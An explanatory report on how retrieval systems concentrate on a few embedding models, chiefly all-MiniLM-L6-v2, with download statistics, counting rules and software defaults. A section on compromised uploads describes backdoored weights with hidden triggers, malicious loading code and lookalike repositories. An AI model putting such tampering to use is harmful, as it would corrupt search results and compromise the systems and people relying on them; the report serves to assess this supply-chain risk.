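# Concentration of retrieval systems on a few popular embedding models from public hubs

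## What is an embedding model, and how does a retrieval system get one?

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines, customer-support bots and document assistants use these models to find passages that match a question in meaning, even when the wording differs. Training a good one takes a lot of data and some expertise, so most organisations use someone else's. Some pay a company such as OpenAI or Cohere to compute the vectors on its servers. Many others download a finished model from a public site, mainly Hugging Face, where a few small models account for a very large share of downloads. Many unrelated systems therefore run copies of the same few files, and an attacker who compromised one of those files could affect many of these systems.

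### From a text to a ranked list

Take a company with two documents. Document A explains how to reset a password, and document B gives the opening hours of the canteen. An imaginary embedding model with only two numbers per vector turns A into (0.8, 0.6) and B into (0.28, 0.96). An employee types "I can't log in", which the model turns into (0.96, 0.28). The search program then compares the query with each document by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

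$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the numbers position by position, then add), and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. All the vectors here have length 1, so only the numerator matters. For A it is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936, and for B it is 0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96 ≈ 0.538, so the program puts A first.

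Real models use longer vectors. *Pretrained Models*, a documentation page for Sentence Transformers, a popular Python library that runs embedding models, has an example with 1,024 numbers per text. The query is which planet people call the Red Planet. A sentence about iron minerals giving Mars its reddish colour scores 0.61, one about Jupiter being the largest planet scores 0.44, and one about photosynthesis scores 0.19. A search by shared words would probably have ranked the Jupiter sentence first, because it contains "planet" and the Mars sentence does not. A search program that returns only the best match uses only the order of the scores, and a shift of less than 0.18 would have reversed the first two.

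A retrieval system encodes its documents once, in advance, so that it doesn't have to run the model over the whole collection for every question. It stores the resulting vectors in a vector index, each with a pointer back to its text. When a question comes in, the model encodes only the query, and the index returns the closest entries. Long documents are usually split into passages because models have a limit on input length. The most downloaded embedding model on Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cuts off anything beyond 256 word pieces, according to Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a reference page from a search-software company.

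In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the question and the top-ranked passages, and writes an answer from them. The embedding model therefore largely determines what material the answer can draw on. If it ranks passages badly, the system doesn't produce an error. The language model receives irrelevant passages and either replies that it has no answer or makes one up.

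### Why one model must encode both sides

Cosine similarity is meaningful only if the same model produced both vectors. Suppose a second imaginary model works exactly like the first, except that it writes its two numbers in the opposite order. On its own, it works just as well, because the similarity between any two of its vectors is the same as before. But if the company keeps its old index and encodes the query with the second model, the query becomes (0.28, 0.96). Its similarity to the password document falls to 0.80 and its similarity to the canteen document rises to 1.0, so the system gives an employee who cannot log in the document about lunch times.

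Real models differ by much more than a swapped pair of numbers. *Map of Encoders* (Zhang and Bollegala, 2026) compared 1,101 publicly available models and describes the vector spaces of independently trained ones as "often misaligned and incomparable". The models' vectors ranged from 384 to 4,096 numbers in length. Comparing vectors of different lengths fails outright, which at least makes the mistake noticeable.

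A company that switches models has to encode its whole collection again. If the model file changes after the company has built its index, new query vectors can also stop matching the stored ones, even if no one decided to switch.

### What a program downloads

Hugging Face's public site for sharing models is usually called the Hub. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but Hugging Face still owns the Hub. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Nvidia still needs regulatory clearance and aims to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

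A developer rarely needs to visit the site. With the Sentence Transformers library, one line is enough:

```python
model = SentenceTransformer("sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2")
```

The part before the slash is an account on the Hub, and the part after it is a repository, the versioned folder that holds the model. On the first run, the library downloads the files it needs, saves them to disk and loads the model into the program. The line doesn't specify a version, so the library uses the newest one.

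The repository behind that line, Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, is fairly typical. Its largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. One copy of the weights takes up 90.9 megabytes, as expected for 22.7 million parameters at four bytes each. The repository contains several copies in formats for different software (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Rust, ONNX), so two programs that name the same model may load different files.

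The weights come with some much smaller files. The tokenizer, about 466 kilobytes, cuts a text into word pieces and gives each piece a number. The configuration files describe the shape of the network and the steps a text goes through. The network produces a vector for every word piece, and a step called pooling turns these into a single vector for the text. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages the word-piece vectors, while the newer Qwen3-Embedding models take the last one. Some configurations also store an instruction that the library adds to the start of queries. Changing a few hundred bytes of these settings can change every vector, even if the weights stay the same. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes Qwen3-Embedding, found that leaving out the query instruction lowers retrieval performance by roughly 1 to 5% in most scenarios.

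A repository may also contain code that runs on the user's machine. Some models with an unusual architecture come with their own Python files, which the library runs only if the developer allows it. Less obviously, a file in pickle, an older format for PyTorch weights, can contain instructions that Python executes while opening it. The Hub scans pickle files and lists what they import. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it lists four items, all ordinary parts of PyTorch and Python. That model's repository also offers the weights in safetensors, a newer format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout.

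Finally, the repository keeps a history of its changes. Each change creates a revision, a fixed version identified by a code called a commit hash. According to the log that Sentence Transformers keep for this model, revision c21050a added the Rust copy of the weights on 7 November 2022. Such changes are routine and often come from volunteers. The model dates from August 2021, but Hugging Face list its repository as last updated on 6 March 2025.

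### The main families

Hardly anyone trains an embedding model from scratch. Developers usually start with an encoder, a network that has already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text, and train it further on pairs of related texts. The developers of the Sentence Transformers library trained all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to pick out a given sentence's true partner from a set of randomly sampled sentences. They used about 1.17 billion training pairs, and the work began at a community event organised by Hugging Face. According to the library's documentation, the larger all-mpnet-base-v2 is the best of its general-purpose models, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is five times faster and still good.

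Three other families followed within about two years, and Qwen3-Embedding came in 2025.

| Model or family | Publisher | First release | Parameters | Older model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Sentence Transformers | 2021 | 22.7 million | MiniLM, six-layer version |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Sentence Transformers | 2021 | about 110 million | MPNet |
| E5 (English) | Microsoft | 2022 | about 33, 110 and 335 million | MiniLM and BERT |
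| BGE (English) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 2023 | about 33, 110 and 335 million | BERT-type encoders |
| GTE (English) | Alibaba | 2023 | about 33, 110 and 335 million | MiniLM and BERT |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Alibaba (Qwen team) | 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Qwen3 |

The entries in the last column are more alike than the number of publishers suggests. BERT is an encoder that Google released in 2018, MiniLM is Microsoft's method for compressing models like BERT, and MPNet is a later Microsoft model with much the same architecture. Zhang, Li, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, note that developers mostly built embedding models from encoders like these before turning to large language models. Their own series is built from Qwen3, a family of text-generating models.

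Family names are only a loose guide to what a file contains, though. The GTE name covers both a 33-million-parameter descendant of MiniLM and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters and comes from a language model. In Qwen's published results for the English part of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, that large GTE model averages 70.72. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model averages 70.70 with less than a tenth of the parameters, but it is still about 26 times the size of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a disadvantage for anyone who wants to run search on an ordinary processor.

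### Three kinds of compromised upload

A compromised upload is a model file or repository that someone has changed or published to do harm. What the attacker gains depends on which part of the upload is harmful.

Altered weights are the hardest kind of tampering to notice. The file keeps its name, format and size, and it loads normally. In a format like safetensors, it doesn't give the attacker access to the machine, but it does let them influence rankings, and so which passages people or language models read. The weights can also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into them that stays hidden in everyday use until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

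Altered code is closer to ordinary malware. Code that runs while a model loads has the same permissions as the program loading it, which on a company server may include access to the document collection and the passwords for other systems. It can run without changing the quality of the search results. Altered configuration usually does less damage on its own. A wrong pooling setting, for example, spoils all search results, and users tend to complain.

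To create a lookalike, an attacker opens an account and publishes a repository under the same name as a popular model or a similar one, leaving the real model unchanged. Lookalikes are hard to spot because the Hub already hosts many similar models. Zhang and Bollegala counted 17,515 sentence encoders on it, and among the closest relatives of BGE's large English model they found one under another account, katanemo, with a measured distance of zero from the original. Nothing suggests that this copy is malicious. People republish models for ordinary reasons, and the permissive licences of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding allow it, so a familiar name under an unfamiliar account is not in itself a warning sign.

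To alter the weights or code in a popular repository, an attacker needs write access, through a maintainer's account or through the Hub itself. If the attack succeeds, every program that names that repository and fetches its newest version receives the altered files. Anyone can publish a lookalike, but it starts with no users, and a program that already names the real model won't download it.

Download counts do not show how many systems a bad file would reach. A test server that downloads a model a hundred times a day makes a hundred file requests but is only one deployment (one running system that uses the model), and if nobody relies on its results, a corrupted ranking there does no harm. A hospital search tool that saved its copy in 2022 and has worked offline since makes no requests. Doctors may depend on it daily, but if someone altered the file on the Hub tomorrow, the change would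 not reach it.

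## How concentrated are downloads of embedding models?

Despite these limits, download counts are the best public evidence of which models are popular, and they are very uneven. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examines the 3,000 most-downloaded repositories on the Hub as of 9 July 2026. Together they had 2.81 billion downloads in the previous 30 days, the period the Hub's public figure covers. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million of these, or 9.1%.

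The ten most popular repositories accounted for 24.8% of the downloads in Friedman's sample, the top 100 for 53.4% and the top 1,000 for 89.2%. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about five times as many downloads as the average of the other nine in the top ten, and about 3,600 times as many as the 3,000th-ranked repository. Only one of the ten, Qwen3-0.6B, is tagged for text generation. The others are mostly small models that encode, rank or classify.

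These percentages are shares of the sample, which excludes almost three million other repositories on the Hub. Including them would probably make little difference. Bourdois (2025) found in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* that 1,000 popular models accounted for 77.89% of all downloads in the Hub's history. If the top 1,000 have a similar share of recent downloads, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has roughly 8% of the Hub's total.

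The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's review of the year, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 221 million a month. That average is consistent with the 142 million downloads in January given by Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* (2026) and the 255.4 million Friedman found in July. Over the same seven months, theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) gives about 2 billion downloads for the entire Qwen family, which developers use as a base for new models more than any other family.

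The most downloaded models generally did not get the most public attention. Only one model appeared in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had only 5,156 likes. None of the top 25 by downloads was from 2026, and thirteen had a listed date of 2022. Some of those thirteen are probably older, because the Hub did not record creation dates before 2022 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

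### The Gini coefficient

Friedman also gives a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income or wealth. It is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single model has all of them. For $n$ models with downloads $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an average of $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in downloads between all pairs of models, counting each pair twice. Suppose three models have 1 download each and a fourth has 97. Three pairs have a difference of 96 and the other three have no difference, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 96 = 576. The average is 25 downloads, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, and the Gini coefficient is 576 / 800 = 0.72.

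Friedman's figure for the 3,000 repositories is about 0.78, but it depends heavily on where the sample stops. Adding four models with no downloads to the four in the example raises the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.86. The top 3,000 leave out almost all the unpopular models, so the coefficient for the whole Hub must be much higher.

In the Summer 2026 figures, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. The Gini coefficient is therefore at least about 0.977 (0.992 − 0.015), regardless of how downloads divide within each group. But a value this close to 1 mostly reflects how easy it is to upload a model. On the Hub, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and they would raise the coefficient even if the popular models were downloaded equally often. The leading model's share of downloads is more useful for estimating the damage from one bad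 file.

### Shares within retrieval

all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 9.1% is a share of everything in the sample, including speech recognisers and image classifiers. A developer who needs to search text has a much narrower choice. Friedman sorted the downloads by the task that each repository lists, and three of the categories belong wholly or partly to retrieval. The next table shows how large a share the model has, depending on which of them one includes.

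| Categories included | Share of the sample | Downloads in 30 days | all-MiniLM-L6-v2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 17.5% | 492 million | 52% |
| Sentence similarity and feature extraction | 24.3% | 683 million | 37% |
| Sentence similarity, feature extraction and text ranking | 28.4% | 798 million | 32% |

The category in the first row (52%) is too narrow. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) lists its BGE-M3 model under sentence similarity and its bge-large-en-v1.5 under feature extraction, although people use both to encode text for search. The last row is too broad because it includes text ranking, which mainly covers rerankers. These models read a query and a passage together and score the pair, typically to re-sort the results of an embedding model's search. The middle row is probably the fairest estimate for embedding models, though some feature-extraction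 models are unrelated to retrieval.

Another common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), gives more weight to the leader. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so $n$ equally popular models have an HHI of $1/n$. In the middle row, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone contributes 0.37² ≈ 0.14, about the same as the total HHI for seven equally popular models. When only sentence similarity is counted, it contributes 0.27, which corresponds to fewer than four equally popular models.

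The models closest to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in downloads often come from the same publisher. *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-onnx*, a page by the search-software vendor Mixpeek that repeats Hub counts, listed eight sentence-similarity models in about April 2026. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 led with 213.1 million monthly downloads, followed by a related multilingual model with 37.8 million and all-mpnet-base-v2 with 34.8 million. Four of the eight models belonged to the Sentence Transformers account, and together they had 87% of the listed downloads.

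### How far behind are the other families?

The leading BGE, E5 and Qwen3-Embedding checkpoints are downloaded far less than all-MiniLM-L6-v2. BAAI's *bge large en v1.5* and the pages by Wang (the Microsoft researcher who publishes E5 under a personal account) and Qwen show the Hub's counts for their own models. The figures for two other BGE models come from Huggngfaecbro's *Embedding*, a Hub user's list of models, and Mixpeek's *Feature Extraction Models*, another of the vendor's catalogue pages. The counts were taken up to three months apart, so the ratios to all-MiniLM-L6-v2's July count are approximate.

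| Checkpoint | Downloads in 30 days | Date in 2026 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 49.1 million | about May | 5 times as many | Mixpeek |
| BGE-M3 | 35.2 million | July | 7 times | Huggngfaecbro |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 11.7 million | August | 22 times | BAAI |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 7.0 million | August | 36 times | Qwen |
| multilingual-e5-small | 6.4 million | June | 40 times | Wang |
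| multilingual-e5-large | 5.2 million | June | 50 times | Wang |
| multilingual-e5-base | 4.2 million | June | 61 times | Wang |

The comparison for GTE has to use older numbers. In about early 2025, the profile of Long, one of GTE's developers, showed between 1.2 and 1.5 million monthly downloads for each of the three original English checkpoints. *Embedding Models*, by grx96, lists 87.3 million for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in late 2024, about 57 times as many as the most popular of the three. These counts leave out part of GTE's use because the database company Supabase publishes gte-small under its own account. That model was popular enough to put Supabase 48th in Bourdois's ranking of all publishers on the Hub.

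Combining each family's checkpoints narrows the gap, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 still has more downloads. Wang's eight E5 text embedding models had about 21.6 million downloads in total in June 2026, a twelfth of all-MiniLM-L6-v2's July count. Five BGE embedding models had 58.6 million in total in spring 2026, according to BAAI's *BGE*, when all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 3.6 times as many.

Monthly download counts can change quickly, so small differences in the table mean little. Between spring and about May, bge-small-en-v1.5 rose from 22.6 million to 49.1 million, and BGE-M3 rose from 16.9 million in spring to 35.2 million in July. A popular program that began loading these models, or a few large operators that restart their servers often, would explain the jumps better than a sudden doubling in the number of organisations searching with them, which seems unlikely for models that date from 2024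 or earlier.

From late 2024 to July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2's monthly downloads nearly tripled, while BGE-M3's grew almost twelvefold from 3.03 million. The leader therefore went from having 29 times as many downloads as BGE-M3 to 7 times as many, but its lead grew from 84 million to 220 million downloads a month.

### A few publishers

Concentration by publisher also matters, because one account can control many repositories. The Hub had counted 45.4 billion downloads in total by 1 October 2025, according to figures Bourdois collected that day. The 50 most-downloaded publishers accounted for 80.22% of these downloads and owned 72,423 models, or 3.41% of those on the Hub.

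Bourdois treats related accounts as one publisher, so Google's total covers four accounts. Sentence Transformers ranks third by this method, after Google and Meta, but first if accounts are counted separately. The project comes from a university laboratory in Darmstadt. Bourdois attributes 4.8 billion downloads to German publishers and 79% of those to Sentence Transformers, or about 3.8 billion. That is roughly 8% of all downloads in the Hub's history.

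The other families in the table also have publishers in the top 50. BAAI is 11th, Alibaba, which includes Qwen and GTE, is 12th, and Wang's personal account is 29th.

Text encoders, the type of network behind most older embedding models, account for more than 45% of downloads in Bourdois's data, while text generators of the kind that run chatbots account for 9.5%. The encoder category is much wider than embedding models, since it includes plain BERT and many classifiers, so its share doesn't measure downloads for retrieval. Still, the data show that the popularity of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is part of a wider pattern in which small, older models get a large share of downloads. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters had 40%.

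### What the Hub counts as a download

These figures count file requests, not people or systems. A repository holds many files, and if Hugging Face counted every file, a single user could register as ten or twenty downloads. It therefore counts only requests for certain "query files", as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains. The default is config.json, a small file that describes the network, but some libraries have their own rules.

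Hugging Face's download count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only information about the file, such as its size or version. A program that already has the model on disk can therefore add to the count. When the program starts, its library often checks with the Hub whether the saved files are current. If they are, the library transfers no weights, but a check on a query file still counts as a download.

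The Hub counts repeated requests from the same user separately in these figures, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, though, it counts everything one IP address fetches from a repository within five minutes as a single download. Outsiders see only the total, but publishers with an expensive enough subscription can get a log of individual requests for their own models, which separates HEAD requests from actual transfers.

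Much of the traffic is automated. Software teams commonly run tests after every code change, often on a fresh machine with no saved files, so each run downloads the model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta that few people otherwise use. Coding agents have recently become another source of requests, according to The AI Wire.

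This can greatly distort the count. An online shop might run its search service in 1,000 containers (separate copies of a program, each with its own files) and restart them all every night. If each container makes one counted request when it starts, the shop adds 1,000 requests to the count every night, while the hospital that has run its search tool offline since 2022 adds none.

| Measure | Online shop | Hospital |
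|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the past 30 days | 30,000 | 0 |
| Downloads in the past year | 365,000 | 0 |
| Downloads in the past 30 days, counting each user once a day | 30 | 0 |
| Deployments running today | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that the Hub recognises the shop's containers as one user. The shop could also reduce its count to zero, without affecting its customers, by storing the model inside the container and turning off the check for new versions. A model's download count depends partly on how engineers set it up to run. all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 255.4 million downloads could come from about 8,500 operators like this shop, or from 8.5 million programs that each start once a day.

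The count can also be too low, because the Hub records nothing when someone fetches the weights without requesting a query file. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer reports this problem with a model that users fetched by a direct link or through Hugging Face's Python library. The developer added a dummy configuration file, and the Hub counted requests for it.

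All-time totals have had a different fault. In June 2026, a user who recorded them daily noticed that some were falling (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, dropped by 10.4% in five days, which should be impossible for a running total. Hugging Face staff confirmed that the issue was known. An error of that size matters when measuring daily growth, but it is small compared with a lead of 7 or 40 times.

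Download counts are also safer to compare among embedding models than with other kinds of model. Friedman warns that counting rules differ between libraries, but most of the checkpoints in the table above load through Sentence Transformers, so the same rule probably applies to them. Automated requests could still inflate one model's count more than the others', especially if the model is small and convenient for tests.

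Installs of the sentence-transformers package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, measure something slightly different from Hub downloads. A team usually installs the package when it builds a program, whereas the finished program may contact the Hub every time it starts. Nightly restarts at the shop would therefore add nothing to the PyPI count. But automated builds inflate both counts, and a company that keeps its own copies of packages and models can be missing from both. PyPI also doesn't record which model the user loads after installing the package. Installs are therefore an imperfect proxy for use of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In Friedman's sample, models tagged for Sentence Transformers had about 753 million downloads, two thirds of them for other models. Some programs also run the ONNX copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 without the package.

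### Why one total is twenty times another

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the Hub's internal records to count 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Bourdois's total, only about a month later, was 45.4 billion.

The extra month accounts for little of the 43 billion difference. Even at the rate of July 2026, when the top 3,000 models had 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days, it would add only about 3 billion. Longpre and colleagues also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. These were more than half of the models on the Hub, but the remaining models had 97.6% of the downloads.

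Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from repeated requests. Longpre and colleagues counted only one download per user per day (presumably for each model), while the Hub's public count includes every request for a query file. On average, each download in their data corresponds to about twenty in the public count, but most users may make one or two requests a day while a few large operators make thousands, as in the shop example, where the ratio is 1,000 to 1.

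The ratio of twenty describes the whole Hub over five years, so it may not apply to all-MiniLM-L6-v2's 255.4 million downloads. This model's own ratio could be well above or below twenty. A small model that loads in seconds may appear in more automated tests than a large one. If the model's ratio is above twenty, its lead over its rivals is smaller than the public counts suggest.

### Has concentration increased?

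To measure trends over time, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They found that concentration fell for several years and then rose again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, brought in thousands of hobbyists and small groups who published their own versions, and the large companies' share fell. In 2025, both the Gini coefficient and the HHI started to rise, mainly because of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

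We can learn little about embedding models from this, because the filter removes almost all the relevant data. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dates from 2021, so none of its 2025 downloads count. It isn't among the ten most-downloaded models in the all-time ranking, which uses the same filter.

Longpre and colleagues use the filter because they think that outdated software keeps loading models from before 2023 without meaningful use, and that better models usually appear within a year. If that is true of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, its huge download count comes mostly from old programs and automated tests.

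The argument is plausible for text generators, since a user can often switch to a newer one by changing a line of code. Switching the model in a retrieval system also means re-encoding the documents, so a company may have good reason to keep a model from 2021, especially if the search results are good enough. A filter that discards all downloads after the first year would also exclude this use. The download count of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also nearly tripled between late 2024 and July 2026. That is hard to attribute to old programs alone, so new programs must be loading it too, even if many of them are tests.

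The public download count can't show how much of the traffic is real use, and Longpre and colleagues are right to distrust it. Requests that involve no real use may still matter for security, because malicious code in a model repository could harm a test machine even if nobody uses its search results.

Other data from the same study suggest that encoders still have a large share of downloads after repeated requests are removed. Among the most popular models, those for text embedding and classification had 28.5% of deduplicated downloads in 2023 and 22.9% in 2025. Their share has fallen as text generators have become more popular, but it is still too large to dismiss as an artefact of restarting containers.

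### Use that the Hub doesn't see

The Hub records no download when a company buys embeddings from OpenAI or Cohere, or pays another company to run an open model. OpenRouter, which resells access to AI models, reports on its *bge-m3* page that BGE-M3 processes 10.2 billion tokens (word pieces) a week through its service, or about 40 million texts if the average text has 256 tokens. At the listed price of one cent per million tokens, a week's use costs about $102. The companies that run the model for OpenRouter may have downloaded it only a few times.

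There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for the share of retrieval systems that use paid embedding services. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue among AI models in general. Those figures shouldn't be applied to embedding models, because a free 91-megabyte file that runs on an ordinary processor is a much stronger competitor to a paid service than a large open chatbot is. The 52% or 37% share calculated above is a share of Hub downloads only, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2's share of all retrieval systems must be lower if paid services have a substantial part of the market.

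Searching public code on GitHub for model names would show what developers choose better than download counts do, because a project that downloads its model again every time it restarts would still count once. But companies keep most of their code private, and many public projects are abandoned exercises. A program that uses a library's default may also not name a model, so a good study would have to check each library's defaults too.

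A model's download count also leaves out downloads of copies hosted on other sites. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, has its own download links for several Sentence Transformers models. Copies on the Hub itself have separate counts. For example, the software project xberg keeps unmodified weights of models including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BGE and E5 in its *Embedding Models* repository, and its users' downloads count toward that repository. xberg's software also checks each file against a stored fingerprint, so a later change to an original repository wouldn't reach those users.

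The largest gap in these counts may be China, where Hugging Face is not accessible, as Bourdois points out. Developers there can use other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The *gte-base* page for Xinference, a program that runs AI models, lists both ModelScope and Hugging Face as sources for the same GTE checkpoint. BGE, GTE and Qwen3-Embedding come from Chinese developers and probably have many users in China, so the Hub's counts understate their popularity more than that of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The tables above leave out anyone who downloads GTE from ModelScope, and an attacker who altered only the Hugging Face repository wouldn't reach them.

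## Why do so many systems use the same few models?

Many developers never choose an embedding model, because the software they build on has a default model that it loads when the user names none. Chroma, for example, is a vector database, a program that stores and searches vectors. A developer can create a collection of documents in it with one line:

```python
collection = client.create_collection(name="my_collection")
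```

Chroma's *Embedding Functions* explains that if a user doesn't specify a model, Chroma uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and downloads the files automatically. Several other popular programs have the same default or a very similar one. Changing the model takes work once a collection exists.

### Which models are the defaults?

Spring AI, a framework for adding AI features to Java programs, also uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default (Spring AI, *Transformers (ONNX) Embeddings*). Tzolov and Chacko's *Class TransformersEmbeddingModel* still listed this default in December 2026. AnythingLLM and Open WebUI, two applications that let people question their own documents without programming, have the same default. Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* omits "v2" from the model's name, but a guide for Open WebUI users from ICER (2025), a computing centre at Michigan State University, gives the full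 name.

The other common default is bge-small-en-v1.5. *RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation)* lists it as the default for Easy RAG, a simplified setup in LangChain4j, another Java framework. *FastEmbed* lists the same default for the small embedding library of that name, from the makers of the Qdrant vector database. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks used mainly with Python, offer FastEmbed wrappers that keep this default, though LlamaIndex's own default is a paid OpenAI model.

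| Software | Default model | Where the weights come from | Version loaded | Documentation from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma (Python) | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Chroma's converted copy, on Amazon's storage service | The file Chroma keeps there | May 2026 |
| Chroma (JavaScript) | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Converted copy on the Hub, under the account Xenova | Newest ("main") | Package 0.1.8 |
| Chroma (Sentence Transformers wrapper) | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Original repository | Newest | Undated |
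| Spring AI | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Spring AI's converted copy, on GitHub | Newest ("main") | December 2026 |
| Open WebUI | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Original repository, preloaded | No fixed revision; automatic updates off | August 2025 |
| AnythingLLM | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Xenova's copy on the Hub, or AnythingLLM's own server | Unspecified | Undated |
| LangChain4j (Easy RAG) | bge-small-en-v1.5 | Bundled with the software | Fixed by the package version | Package 1.2.0-beta8 |
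| Qdrant (FastEmbed) | bge-small-en-v1.5 | Downloaded on first use | Unspecified | April 2025 |
| LangChain (FastEmbed wrapper) | bge-small-en-v1.5 | Through FastEmbed | Unspecified | May 2026 |
| LlamaIndex (FastEmbed wrapper) | bge-small-en-v1.5 | Through FastEmbed | Unspecified | August 2026 |
| LlamaIndex | text-embedding-ada-002 | None: a paid OpenAI service | OpenAI decides | June 2026 |

The eleven rows reflect only seven decisions, because three rows come from Chroma and three others go back to FastEmbed. Four of the seven makers chose all-MiniLM-L6-v2, two chose bge-small-en-v1.5 and one chose an OpenAI model.

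Even these decisions may not all be independent, since developers sometimes copy a default on purpose. Docs.rs' *mnem-embed-providers 0.1.6* describes a Rust program that mainly defaults to bge-large-en-v1.5, but its developers added all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as an option so that the vectors would match those of Chroma's default.

None of the confirmed defaults is an E5, GTE or Qwen3-Embedding model. Spring AI's documentation uses e5-small-v2 to show how to configure a different model, and Quarkiverse's *Jlama Embedding Models* includes it in a sample configuration for Quarkus, another Java framework. A developer has to copy those settings to get E5, because neither example makes it the default. Spring AI uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 if nothing is set.

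Some products offer a short list of models instead. Helidon, also a Java framework, has three settings for models that run inside the program: all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a quantized version of it (which stores each number less precisely to save space), and a file that the user supplies. Adobe's *All-Mini LM (local) embedding model configuration options* (2026) describes the same model as a local option in its software. In both cases the developer chooses, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is the easiest way to avoid a paid service.

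### Vendors' own copies

Most programs in the table that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2 don't load it from the original repository. Chroma converted the model to ONNX, a format that many programs can run without PyTorch. Chroma's *ONNX Embedding Model* explains that the Sentence Transformers library would have brought in many other packages, some of which didn't work on newer versions of Python. To check the conversion, the developers compared vectors from the original and converted models and ran both models on a standard test of sentence similarity.

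Spring AI needs a converted copy of the model because it runs in Java. According to Tessl, which publishes documentation for software packages, the default tokenizer is a file on the main branch of Spring AI's GitHub repository. Anyone who can change that branch can therefore change what new installations load. Existing installations may keep the old files for a long time because Spring AI saves what it downloads.

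AnythingLLM doesn't include the embedding model's weights in its application, so it has to download them. AnythingLLM's *Fetch failed error on embed* tells users with a strict firewall to unblock Hugging Face and, if that fails, the company's own file server. The program needs the connection only once, because it then saves the model to disk.

LangChain4j puts embedding model weights inside Java packages. LangChain4j's all-MiniLM-L6-v2 package needs no download at run time, according to Tessl, and its bge-small-en-v1.5 package also runs offline. Sonatype, which runs the main public archive of Java packages, lists one exact version of the bge-small package as a requirement of Easy RAG. Publishers can't replace a released version in that archive, so the weights stay the same until the developer upgrades.

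Other vendors host copies on the Hub under their own accounts. Software Mansion's *Variable* gives the address of a copy for mobile apps, which the company's software loads at the tag "v0.7.0". A tag is a readable name for a revision. It is more stable than "main", but the account's owner can move it to a different revision, whereas a commit hash always refers to the same one. KimtOS's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* is a copy of Xenova's copy, and the company serves it to users of its browser extension from another server. The developers did this so that the extension wouldn't fetch a model from someone else's repository while running.

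New users who accept the default model in Chroma for Python or in Spring AI add nothing to the download count of the original all-MiniLM-L6-v2. AnythingLLM users add at most to the count for Xenova's version. These defaults therefore can't directly explain why the original's count is so high.

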